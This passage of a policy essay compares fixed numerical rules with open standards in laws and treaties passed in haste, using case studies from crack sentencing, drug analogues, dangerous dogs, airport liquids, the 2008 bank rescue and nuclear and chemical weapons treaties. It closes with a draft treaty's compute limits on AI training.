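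Small numbers account for part of this. If an average of 230 people died each year in unconnected crashes, chance alone would often move the total up or down by 15. Montana's deaths rose by 17% from 2001 to 2002, while national deaths rose by only 2%. But chance would seldom produce a swing as large as the one between 1996 and 1997, so weather, alcohol, traffic volume or the visitors Goke described may have contributed. A Highway Patrol data specialist told the Flathead Beacon that it was unclear whether higher speeds had caused the deaths.

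A better study would compare daytime traffic deaths in Montana with deaths at night, when the state kept a numerical speed limit throughout. A bad winter or an increase in traffic should affect both, so a rise only in daytime deaths would be stronger evidence that the daytime rule contributed. Researchers would also need data on miles driven and car speeds in each period.

Even that study could not isolate the effect of vague wording, because the 1995 change altered both the law's strictness and its form. After a fixed limit of 65 gave way to a duty to be reasonable, drivers might have sped up because the duty was unclear or because it allowed faster driving. To separate the two explanations, a state would have to replace its standard with a numerical limit at the speed officers already tolerated. Montana came close to doing this by accident in 1999 if most officers had been tolerating about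 75. But nobody can say what the old limit was in practice, because officers had no common guideline.

The Highway Patrol's report for 2002 casts some doubt on the idea that an empty road makes speed harmless. Nearly 70% of that year's deaths came from single-vehicle crashes, and Montanans were most likely to die in such crashes in daylight on dry pavement, the conditions of Stanko's drive. People also do most of their driving in those conditions, so the figures don't show that a mile driven in good conditions is more dangerous than a mile driven in snow. But a fixed limit may be less over-inclusive on a clear Sunday morning than the driver believes, especially given how generously drivers judge themselves.

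### Nobody has tested the drafters

All these researchers studied people following or applying laws, not writing them. No study appears to have tested whether lawmakers under a deadline choose worse numbers than those with time, fall back on open wording as Diver expected, or avoid mistakes by copying a number from another statute. The compliance experiments also provide little evidence about large companies, which can redesign a product to fit a threshold, lobby for a different threshold and pay lawyers to read every clause.

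Researchers could run a first test without a real emergency. They could give legislative drafters a description of an unfamiliar technology and a purpose for the law, then ask some for a rule and others for a standard, with either an afternoon or a month to write it. Company lawyers would use each draft to advise on cases the drafters hadn't seen, some involving later versions of the technology, and retired judges would decide the same cases. The researchers could record how long the advice took, how often the judges disagreed, and how often the outcome defeated the law's purpose.

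That would give rough estimates of several quantities that the economic models leave unspecified, including the loss from a bright line drawn in haste. It would not capture the votes, lobbying and fear of blame that shape a real bill in a crisis. The only evidence on those is what legislatures have passed.

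## Four laws made in haste

Len Bias, a college basketball star, died of cocaine poisoning on June 19, 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. President Reagan signed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act 130 days later. For drugs already on the market, Congress set weights in grams above which a judge had to impose at least five or ten years in prison. To cover drugs that chemists had yet to make, it also banned anything "substantially similar" to certain substances on the government's list. The rule and the standard are easier to compare because the same legislators passed both in a single Act.

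### The cocaine weights

Crack is cocaine powder cooked into a smokable form. Under the 1986 Act, trafficking in 500 grams of powder or five grams of crack brought a minimum sentence of five years. The minimum rose to ten years at 5,000 grams of powder or 50 grams of crack. In *Take another crack at that cocaine law*, Sterling (2006) compared the 5,000 grams to a briefcase full and the 50 grams to a candy bar. Sterling had written the House bill behind the law as a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee.

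Congress wanted federal agents to concentrate on the top of the drug trade and leave street dealers to the states. It intended the ten-year minimum for "major" traffickers, who ran whole organizations, and the five-year minimum for "serious" ones, who managed the retail supply. Congress used drug weight as a proxy for rank. Senator Robert Byrd told colleagues that they could identify the kingpins by the amount of drugs involved.

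The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, later traced how Congress arrived at the weights. Staff of a House subcommittee asked drug agents and prosecutors what quantities a high-ranking dealer would handle, but the subcommittee held no hearings. Its bill set the crack thresholds at 20 and 100 grams, so one gram of crack counted as much as 50 grams of powder. A bill introduced for the Reagan administration used a ratio of 20 to 1. The Senate then raised the ratio to 100 to 1, and the Commission found no discussion of that figure in the record. Senator Charles Mathias complained that nobody had been given an adequate opportunity to study the package.

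Diver expected large assemblies to agree more easily on open wording than on an exact line. But hardly anyone in Congress wanted to argue for a lighter crack penalty that autumn, so members could agree on a number by choosing a tougher one. Sterling wrote that the weights did not come from comparing the two drugs, and that Congress had no clear understanding of drug trafficking or the metric system. Sterling was by then campaigning to change the law, but was also admitting a personal mistake, and the sparse record supports the account.

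Congress was also wrong about the death that had prompted it to act quickly. Newspapers had reported that Bias probably died from smoking cocaine, and participants in a Senate hearing on crack that July cited the case 11 times. A year later, a teammate testified that Bias had snorted powder.

A hearing might have brought up older evidence too. In 1970, Congress had repealed nearly all mandatory minimum sentences for drug offenses, partly because it thought harsh fixed penalties made prosecutors reluctant to bring some cases. Sixteen years later, it restored mandatory minimums without a committee report on the Act's main provisions.

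The crack rule was badly over-inclusive for its purpose. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy* (2007) found that 55.4% of a random sample of 1,172 crack offenders were street-level dealers. Murphy (2002), then the Commission's chair, had already told senators that the minimums applied most often to low-level crack sellers, contrary to what Congress intended. Sterling (2007), in *Cocaine Sentencing Policy*, gave the typical amount in federal crack prosecutions as 52 grams, just over the threshold Congress had set for kingpins.

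The rule was also under-inclusive. Retailers usually make crack near where they sell it, so people higher up the supply chain tend to deal in powder. A supplier with 400 grams of powder fell below the five-year threshold, though retailers could cook that powder into enough crack to put dozens of people over it. The difference in weights therefore favoured the higher-level seller, the opposite of what Congress wanted.

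According to Sterling, the Justice Department shares the blame because it could still have reserved the penalties for important traffickers. Proving that a bag weighs five grams requires only a scale, which is much easier than the long investigation needed to prove that someone runs an organization. A rule that is easy to enforce probably leads officials to pursue the people who are easiest to catch.

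The Commission and Congress then copied the Act's weights, which were originally a guess, and so applied them to thousands more defendants. The Commission was drafting its first guidelines when the Act passed, and it based a table covering every quantity on the thresholds. The ratio of 100 to 1 therefore also determined sentences for amounts too small to trigger the minimums. In 1988, after little debate, Congress added a five-year minimum for simple possession of more than five grams of crack. A first offender caught with any amount of powder or heroin for personal use faced at most one year.

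In 1995, the Commission recommended against the ratio and voted to treat the two forms of cocaine equally in its guidelines, but Congress blocked the change before it took effect. The Commission repeated its criticism in 1997, 2002 and 2007. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2007 Report to the Congress* (2007) states that Congress had acted on none of the earlier recommendations. Sterling attributed the delay to legislators' fear of seeming soft on drugs. The original weights lasted 23 years and nine months, until August 3, 2010, when Congress raised them to 28 and 280 grams and abolished the minimum for possession. The new weights cut the ratio to about 18 to 1.

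The number of crack offenders sentenced in federal courts then fell from 4,730 in 2010 to 2,366 in 2014, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015). The new thresholds don't account for all of the decline, because the numbers had begun falling after 2008, by which time the Commission had reduced its guideline sentences and the Supreme Court had given judges more freedom to depart from the ratio. *Mandatory Minimum Policy Reform and the Sentencing of Crack Cocaine Defendants* also points to reforms that began around 2007 and finds that the 2010 Act helped the trend continue.

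During the long wait for a correction, the error fell heavily on black defendants. They made up 81.8% of federal crack offenders in 2006, when the average crack sentence was 122 months, against 85 for powder. Some of the gap in sentence length reflected criminal records and the use of weapons, so it overstates the effect of the ratio.

### Drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones

Sellers can get around a list of banned drugs by changing a few atoms in a banned molecule. The new compound is not on the list, though it may have the same effect. Under the part of the 1986 Act known as the Analogue Act, prosecutors can treat such a compound as a banned drug if the seller intends people to consume it. They must show that its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories. They must also show that it has a substantially similar or greater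 effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would.

Congress prepared this standard less hastily than the crack weights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Controlled Substance Analogs Enforcement Act of 1985* (1986) records a hearing on an earlier bill in September 1985, nine months before Bias died. Comparing the two parts of the Act therefore does not cleanly separate the effect of choosing a rule or a standard from the effect of haste.

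The test's first difficulty is that chemists have no agreed measure of similarity. The R Street Institute points out that small changes in a molecule can make a drug stronger or weaker, or give it entirely different effects. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, called the meaning of "substantially similar" an "open question", in a passage quoted in a later opinion on FindLaw. An association of defence lawyers complained in a brief, summarized in NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), that courts in different parts of the country used markedly different tests. Each trial could therefore become a contest between expert chemists, with the expense Kaplow foresaw for an open ban on hazardous substances.

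Stephen McFadden sold white powders called "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. He often labeled them "not for human consumption", or as containing no listed drugs or analogues of them. McFadden tried to evade the Analogue Act's standard by copying its wording onto the packet, rather than by changing the molecule as a seller would to evade a list.

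A jury convicted McFadden on nine counts, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 2015. The opinion, available on FindLaw, required prosecutors to prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled. They could show that the seller knew either that the law controlled it or what features made it an analogue. The jury instructions had not fully explained this, so the justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the mistake mattered.

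McFadden had also argued that a looser reading of the Act would make it unconstitutionally vague. The Court found the text clear enough, and added that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion. Montana's speed clause had no such requirement, so a driver could break it while sincerely believing that 85 mph was reasonable. A legislature that needs open wording in a criminal law can add a knowledge requirement, although a seller may know exactly which compound is in the packet and not know that it is illegal. Chief Justice Roberts illustrated this by asking which of two cough suppressants also taken as recreational drugs, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance.

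The standard can catch people who try to obey it, as it did Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal, who sold incense in a small-town Oklahoma convenience store. When the incense was questioned, they offered to let state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came back, according to Justia's *United States v. Makkar* (2015). Prosecutors charged them anyway, and a jury convicted them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2015) found that the trial judge's instruction on knowledge matched neither the statute nor the McFadden ruling. With a list, the officers could have tested the incense and told the shopkeepers whether to keep selling it.

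The open wording helped prosecutors keep up with new chemistry. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Demott*, the defendants had dealt in two substances that were not yet on any list. The government later added both, and the open standard applied in the meantime. Congress has also gone back to naming drugs, listing a group of synthetic ones in a 2012 law (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* explains that the government has also listed a whole class of several thousand fentanyl-related substances, at first temporarily. Defining a class by its chemistry covers future variants, and a seller's chemist can still tell what is illegal.

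Congress has never replaced the phrase "substantially similar". Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, were still asking the Supreme Court to review the test 38 years after the Act. Precedent has done poorly at its expected role of gradually turning a standard into something like a rule, perhaps because a ruling on one molecule settles little about the next.

### Britain's banned dogs

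Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act followed a spate of widely reported attacks in 1991. The best known, on a six-year-old girl in Bradford, happened on May 18, and the Act became law 68 days later. Parliament banned two types by name, the pit bull terrier and the Japanese Tosa, and gave ministers power to add others bred for fighting. They soon added the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. The ban applies regardless of a dog's behaviour or temperament, as the law firm Penningtons (2018) notes. An owner may not sell or give away a banned dog, so an animal shelter can't rehome even a gentle one.

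Someone has to decide which dogs fall under the Act's four names, so the list is less of a bright line than it looks. The Act covers any dog "of the type known as the pit bull terrier", and in 1993 the High Court held that "type" is wider than "breed". A mongrel can therefore qualify if it has enough of a pit bull's physical characteristics. How many are enough is a matter of degree, so this part of the law is a standard by Clermont's test. It resembles the American ban on substantially similar drugs, where the comparison is between molecules. If the owner disputes the classification, the court presumes the dog is banned unless the owner proves otherwise.

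At first, courts had to order the destruction of any banned dog without an exemption, however harmless. In 1997, Parliament allowed them to spare harmless dogs. More than twenty years later, the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee found that the authorities were still putting down hundreds of harmless dogs a year, according to *Hundreds of dogs killed unnecessarily every year* (Cockburn, 2018).

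Critics also call the law under-inclusive. Dogs killed 30 people between 1991 and 2016, 21 of them in incidents involving types that the Act did not ban, according to an animal-welfare charity's figures in Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs Debate* (2019). First4Lawyers' *Calls for Reform of Dangerous Dogs Act* gives a different count of 37 deaths, 28 of them involving legal breeds. In both counts, the other nine deaths involved banned types. The First4Lawyers page also reports that hospital admissions for dog bites rose 81%, from 4,110 in 2005 to 7,461 in 2017.

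These figures show that the ban missed most of the danger, but not that it chose the wrong dogs. If banned types made up 1% of all dogs, nine deaths out of 30 would make a banned dog about 42 times as likely to kill someone as any other dog. The real share is uncertain, partly because the ban gave owners a reason to hide their dogs' type. A dog that kills someone may also be inspected more closely than one that never bites, and so be more likely to be labelled a "pit bull". The rise in admissions is weak evidence either way, since it began 14 years after the Act and could reflect more dogs or more cautious doctors.

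The Netherlands had a similar ban from 1992 to 2008, and repealed it when a study attributed more bites to common types of dog. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 6th Jun 2022* (2022) cited this as evidence against the British law, but common types would be expected to cause more bites because there are more of them. By 2018, Britain had enforced its list for 27 years without collecting the data needed to test it. In *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018), the British committee asked for an independent review of what makes dogs aggressive and a central database of bites, according to BSAVA's *BVA supports MPs’ call for overhaul of ineffective dangerous dogs law* (2018).

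The government lengthened the list instead. On September 15, 2023, after another series of attacks, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to ban the American XL Bully, a large type that had become popular long after 1991. Ministers made the order for England and Wales 46 days later, using the power in the original Act. Because Britain's Kennel Club did not recognize the XL Bully as a breed, officials published a physical description, including a minimum shoulder height of 20 inches for males and 19 for females. They advised owners who were unsure to take a precautionary approach. Height is easy to measure, but the rest of the description again required judgement.

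Kaplow would have approved of the power to update the list, but ministers added nothing to it for 32 years. They then added the new type in a hurry, after it had already become common.

### The 100 ml limit

On August 10, 2006, British police announced that they had broken up a plot to bomb transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Security officials at first banned nearly all liquids from aircraft cabins. From November 6, 88 days after the announcement, airports in the European Union let passengers carry liquids in containers of up to 100 ml. Officials adopted this limit by regulation, without a vote in any legislature. According to The Independent's *The UK airports that have removed 100ml liquid requirements*, the limit began as a "temporary measure".

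The officials had good reason to choose a number. Security guards had a few seconds for each bag and could not tell water from explosives by looking, so a ban on "dangerous" liquids would have been useless at the checkpoint. Anyone can read "150 ml" on a bottle. But the limit also made guards throw away vast quantities of harmless drinks and shampoo. It was under-inclusive too, because several passengers could each bring small bottles and combine them after security, though having to do so would make a plot harder to carry out.

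Newer scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of a bag, can check containers of up to two litres. The British government told airports to install them by June 1, 2024, after extending an earlier deadline. A week later, the government ordered airports that had complied to restore the 100 ml limit, according to The Independent. The newspaper's *UK airport security rules* reports that the scanners at London City and Teesside had been working well for over a year. Officials said they needed time to improve the checkpoint systems, which had been misidentifying harmless items.

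The European Union restored its 100ml liquid limit on September 1, 2024, and let airports with approved scanners drop it again in July 2025, according to TravelMole's *EU reversal of 100ml liquid limit at airport’s security screening generates confusion* (2025). British airports also began dropping it again that month. Politis' *Heathrow Ends 100ml Liquid Limit After Security Upgrade* reported that Heathrow followed on January 23, 2026, more than 19 years after the limit began, and that some airports with the equipment were still waiting for permission.

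How long the limit outlasted its usefulness depends on whether the scanners were good enough in 2024. If they were, passengers at London City and Teesside put up with an unnecessary rule for about 13 months. Otherwise, the regulators were right to bring it back, and their mistake was to set a deadline for equipment that wasn't ready. Only officials with access to the test results could know, and they have good reason not to publish how well a scanner detects explosives.

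The reversal did most harm to the airports that had adopted the new scanners first. Their European trade association told the Daily Express (2024) that these airports were being "heavily penalised" and that the restriction raised doubts about how far the industry could trust official certification. After this experience, airports may wait for others to buy the next generation of scanners first.

Because regulators had set the limit, they could lift it one airport at a time and restore it within days. Congress would have needed a new statute to make similar changes to the crack weights. But regulators who lift a limit too early risk blame for a bombed airliner, while few people blame them for another year of queues. They also never had to ask a legislature to renew the "temporary" measure.

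The limit spread easily because it was simple. Once many countries had copied it, it became harder to remove, because no country wanted to be the only one to drop it. Passengers can easily learn a limit that is the same everywhere, but Which?'s *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026* warns that a passenger who may carry a two-litre bottle out of London can still lose it on the way home. European officials said they were restoring the limit in 2024 partly to stay in line with international partners.

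### The bank rescue of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act 18 days later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*, the Treasury had asked for money to buy mortgage-related assets that had lost much of their value, to stop the spread of fear about who owned them. The House of Representatives rejected a first version on September 29, and share prices fell sharply.

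The Act let the Treasury Secretary spend up to $700 billion on "troubled assets" owned by financial institutions. These included mortgages and any other financial instrument whose purchase the Secretary, after consulting the head of the Federal Reserve, found necessary for the stability of financial markets. The Congressional Research Service's *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)* notes that the definitions of "troubled asset" and "financial institution" gave the Secretary wide leeway.

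The Secretary, Henry Paulson, used it almost at once. On October 14, 11 days after the Act passed, the Treasury announced that it would buy up to $250 billion in preferred shares from banks and other financial firms. Nine large institutions agreed to take part, and the Treasury made the first payments on October 28, according to a timeline by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The panic had worsened, and buying shares put money into the banks directly. A programme to buy mortgage assets would have taken too long to set up, partly because officials would have had to value each asset.

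If Congress had limited the Act to mortgages and securities based on them, the Treasury would have needed a second vote during the panic from a House that had already rejected the plan once. Of the four statutes, this one offers the best case for open wording, because the facts changed within days and the officials with the power to respond were watching them.

The same wording let the government do things that Congress had not agreed to. Many members had voted for a plan to buy mortgage assets, but the government bought shares instead. In December, after a bill to help the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler failed in the Senate, the government lent them money from the same fund. Whether the Act was over-inclusive depends on its purpose. Rescuing carmakers fits "economic stabilization" but has little to do with troubled assets in banks.

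Congress was much more exact about the limits on the Treasury's power to buy assets than about how the Treasury should use it. That power expired after two years at most. The head of the GAO had to report on the programme every 60 days, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008). In 2010 Congress cut the $700 billion limit to $475 billion, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023). Members could set the original numbers in a hurry because they didn't have to understand the crisis to do so. If $700 billion was too much, the Treasury could leave some of it unspent.

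### How fame selects the cases

The measures differ most in how long a significant correction took, and that varied with who could make it.

| Measure | Days from trigger to law | Who could change how it worked | First significant correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack weights | 130 | Congress | Nearly 24 years |
| Ban on similar drugs | 130 | Congress, and courts by interpretation | No change to the test; Supreme Court ruling on knowledge after 28 years |
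| Banned dogs | 68 | Parliament, with ministers able to add types | About 6 years, when courts could spare harmless dogs |
| 100 ml limit | 88 | Regulators | About 17 years, at the first airports with new scanners |
| Bank rescue | 18 | The Treasury, within broad limits | 11 days |

The rules on crack, dogs and liquids were easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Congress extended the crack penalty to possession within two years, ministers banned the XL Bully in 46 days, and Britain restored the liquids limit in about a week. Anyone who loosened these rules risked being blamed for the next overdose, attack or bombing. The Treasury faced the opposite pressure, because it might be blamed for a panic that changing its plan could have stopped. Whether a law is a rule or a standard may therefore matter less than whether the people who can correct it gain anything by doing so.

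Haste doesn't explain everything. In 1998, Congress halved its thresholds for pure methamphetamine to five and 50 grams, the same as for crack, even though it had had 12 years to consider those numbers and two Commission reports had opposed them. The harm a badly placed line does also depends on the penalty, and a line that triggers a five-year sentence does far more harm than one that triggers a paperwork requirement. But the amount of harm is little evidence of whether a bright-line rule was the right choice.

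The larger difficulty is that these statutes are well known mostly because people objected to them, and there is not much reason to hold an inquiry into a hurried law that worked. A rule's errors are also easier to count than a standard's. The Sentencing Commission could compare drug weights with dealers' roles, but nobody can count the shopkeepers who stopped selling a legal product because they couldn't tell whether it was "substantially similar" to a banned one.

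Suppose a country passes 50 hurried rules and 50 hurried standards, and 10 of each turn out badly. If five of the bad rules become famous but only one of the bad standards does, someone who studies famous failures will find five times as many bad rules as bad standards, though the two forms failed equally often. A fairer sample would include every bill that a legislature rushed through during a period chosen before anyone looked at the results, along with similar bills that it passed slowly.

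The pilots' age limit of 65 and Montana's 1999 speed limits were passed in a hurry but never became notorious, and they give some idea of what is missing. Both rested on work that others had done before the rush. The Senate had no comparable work to rely on when it settled on the 100-to-1 ratio.

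## Fixed lines and open terms in treaties concluded quickly

When Congress banned drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, courts could decide what the phrase meant, and sellers had to accept their rulings. Governments that sign a treaty usually have no such court over them. They can agree to create one, but they rarely give it the power to bind them. Each government therefore tends to decide for itself what an open term means when its own conduct is in question.

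*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates international agreements by how firmly they bind states, how precisely they state what each party must do, and how much authority they delegate to third parties to interpret and apply them. Precision matters more in international law than in domestic law. A country can use a standard such as "due care" because its courts gradually build up precedents that clarify it. International courts and agencies are weaker and less used, so the government bound by an imprecise term usually interprets it too, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

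The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons calls on its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. A government that has kept its weapons for fifty years can say it is still ready to talk, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the treaty had instead limited each country to 500 missile silos, rivals could have counted the silos in satellite photographs. They couldn't have sued a country that exceeded the limit, but they could have built more silos of their own or left the treaty, and other governments would have known why.

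Governments still write many vague terms into treaties, usually on purpose. Like legislators, they find open wording easier to agree on, especially under a deadline. They also give up less sovereignty by using it, and it suits a government that doesn't know whether it will want the same rule in ten years.

How precise a government wants a treaty to be also depends on who will interpret it. When states met in 1998 to found an international criminal court, the United States wanted "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime, because vague ones would have given the judges more power. Without a court, vague definitions would have left each government to judge itself. A government that wants to keep its freedom therefore has reason to prefer vague terms unless a court will interpret them, although vague terms work best with a court.

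Some negotiators have agreed on the open terms first and the numbers later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer consisted mostly of general commitments, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later.

### Ten days in Moscow

American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on July 25. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country.

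The three governments had spent much of the previous eight years arguing about inspection. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a conference of experts concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, but only 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. From a distance, an underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

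For a time the standard American figure was 20 inspections a year. The United States eventually indicated that it could accept seven, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three but withdrew that offer on the first day in Moscow. Kimball and Boese (2003) report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

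At the same meeting, the American and British negotiators said they preferred a complete ban but would accept, without inspections, a ban that covered only three environments, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Each side could already monitor those environments with its own instruments. Drawing the line at the surface of the earth meant that the negotiators no longer had to agree on how many inspections would deter cheating.

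A numerical line would not have helped in the same way, because a line can be definite on paper and still depend on a measurement that nobody outside the country can make. In 1960 the three governments had come close to a treaty that exempted only small underground tests. To enforce it, they would have had to judge the size of an explosion in another country from the shaking it caused. American data suggested that reliable monitoring of events below 4.75 on the Richter scale needed more research.

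The negotiators also deliberately made the ban over-inclusive. It covers "any other nuclear explosion", including explosions for peaceful excavation, because other governments could not have distinguished these from weapon tests without extra controls. An exemption would have reopened the argument about inspectors.

The Moscow talks needed only ten days because most of the work was already done, as with the pilots' age limit and Montana's 1999 speed limits. The United States had raised a three-environment ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused it until shortly before the talks. The US Senate took longer, holding extensive hearings and debating the treaty for almost three weeks before approving it by 80 votes to 19.

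### What the line left out

How well the line worked depends on the purpose in question. The treaty's preamble mentions both ending radioactive contamination and permanently stopping all nuclear tests. The treaty did much to reduce contamination, because the three original parties stopped testing in the open air. France and China, which had not signed, continued such tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

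For the second purpose, the line was badly under-inclusive. The superpowers kept developing weapons by testing them underground for three more decades. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an aggressive programme of such tests to win their support. Kimball and Boese add that ending the most visible tests reduced public pressure for a complete ban. A line that removes the visible part of a problem may make the rest harder to deal with. In July 1963, though, a complete ban was not on offer, because Khrushchev had refused inspectors.

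The line was also hard to change, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. In 1988 six countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests, but at the resulting conference in January 1991 the United States made clear it would block any change. Governments completed a separate treaty banning all tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

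The treaty's one restriction on underground tests shows how governments enforce a precise clause without a court. It prohibits any explosion that causes "radioactive debris" to be present outside the testing country's borders, and sets no minimum amount. In January 1965 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that a Soviet test had leaked too little radioactivity to cause measurable exposure, but that the State Department had still asked Moscow for information. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records that ten years later the United States complained in a diplomatic note about two Soviet tests from 1974 and recalled its complaints about 17 earlier explosions.

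American tests leaked too. In December 1970 the Baneberry test opened a fissure in the Nevada desert and sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. According to Keeny's *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, Canada told Washington that it had detected what was probably debris from the test, but it did not intend to treat the event as a violation. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the superpowers to keep such leaks quiet. Both wanted to keep testing, and a public quarrel would have drawn criticism of all nuclear tests.

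The clause still seems to have had some effect. Containment techniques improved once the treaty restricted leaks, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, and most later American releases were detectable only inside the test site. After Baneberry, the United States stopped testing for seven months and rewrote its procedures. The treaty was not the only cause of these improvements, because American engineers had been trying to contain explosions since 1957, and Baneberry had exposed 86 of the site's own workers to radiation.

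By 1987 Washington was willing to complain in public. According to the newspaper report *Soviet N-test attacked*, it said that debris from a Soviet test that February had crossed the border and that such explosions violated the treaty. The treaty's clear wording made the accusation easy to state, but making it still depended on a government's willingness to do so.

### Five months after Chernobyl

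The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a treaty on reporting such accidents five months later, on September 26. It took effect a month after that and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

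Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the duty to report arises when a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur", has crossed or may cross a border, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government therefore has to judge the likelihood, spread and significance of a release in the first hours of an accident, when it knows least and has strong reasons to hope for the best. The self-serving bias Korobkin describes should be strongest here, because the government making the judgement is also the one that would be embarrassed.

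The convention provides for arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice if a dispute remains unresolved, but governments can opt out. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to the Dutch government record *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Verdragenbank). Even a government that accepts the court's authority would get a ruling long after the radioactive cloud had passed.

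The phrase can leave it unclear whether a government must report a release. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, at levels too low to harm people there. No government declared a release. Later research pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened. Because the levels abroad were so low, even a government that knew of a leak could have argued that it did not have to report it. Other countries could not tell whether the government responsible had hidden an accident, failed to notice one, or correctly concluded that the convention did not require a report.

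The leak from the Soviet test in January 1965 shows the difference between the two wordings. Any debris that crossed the border, however harmless, would have broken the test ban. An equally small leak from a power station would probably not trigger the duty to report, because nobody abroad would have received a measurable dose.

Replacing the convention's open wording with a number would have been difficult. A duty to report any release above a fixed amount of radioactivity would be useless in the first hours, when engineers may not know how much has escaped. The open wording at least covers an accident that has not yet released anything. A better fixed trigger might be an event that nobody at the site could miss, such as an order to evacuate people living outside the fence. This trigger would sometimes produce an unnecessary warning, but an unnecessary warning does far less harm than a missed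 one. It would also miss a leak that led to no evacuation, which is a reason to keep the open duty alongside it.

These two treaties are not a fair test of rules against standards. The test ban stopped superpowers from doing something they valued, while the convention only requires governments to send a message. Governments might obey the convention more often even if its wording is worse.

### A general ban with a list attached

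The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 after many years of negotiation, combines an open term with fixed lists. It bans the use of any chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Its schedules list particular chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may monitor. Governments can hold small amounts of the most dangerous ones, but inspectors track these amounts to the milligram, according to Chemistry World.

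The general ban covered chlorine attacks in Syria although chlorine is on none of the schedules. Once someone has released chlorine over a town, its use as a weapon is clear. Purpose is much harder to establish before an attack, since a tank of chlorine may be meant for purifying water. The schedules help at that stage because inspectors can look for a named nerve agent without having to guess what its owner intends.

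In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a Russian double agent. Soviet chemists had developed Novichok agents during the Cold War, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list them. The attack was still illegal. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents to the schedules, and Russia objected until other governments accepted its proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

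The parties approved the changes on November 27, 2019, the first time they had updated the schedules. The changes took effect for every party at once on June 7, 2020, under a procedure described by the OPCW (2019), which administers the treaty. That was 27 months after the attack, much longer than the 46 days Britain took to act on the XL Bully, though the parties to the test ban have never amended that treaty.

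The new list was out of date in less than three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that the amendment did not cover (Costanzi, 2020). If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, the attackers could have claimed a loophole, much as drug sellers do when they alter a molecule. Because the treaty also had a general ban, the gap affected only what governments had to declare and what inspectors could monitor.

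Besides good wording, this design required the parties to give a permanent organisation the power to inspect and to agree in advance to a way of changing the lists without ratifying a new treaty. Negotiators with two weeks could copy the structure, but they would find it harder to persuade suspicious governments to accept the inspectors.

### Fixed limits in a draft AI treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans, which they fear could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval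 and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

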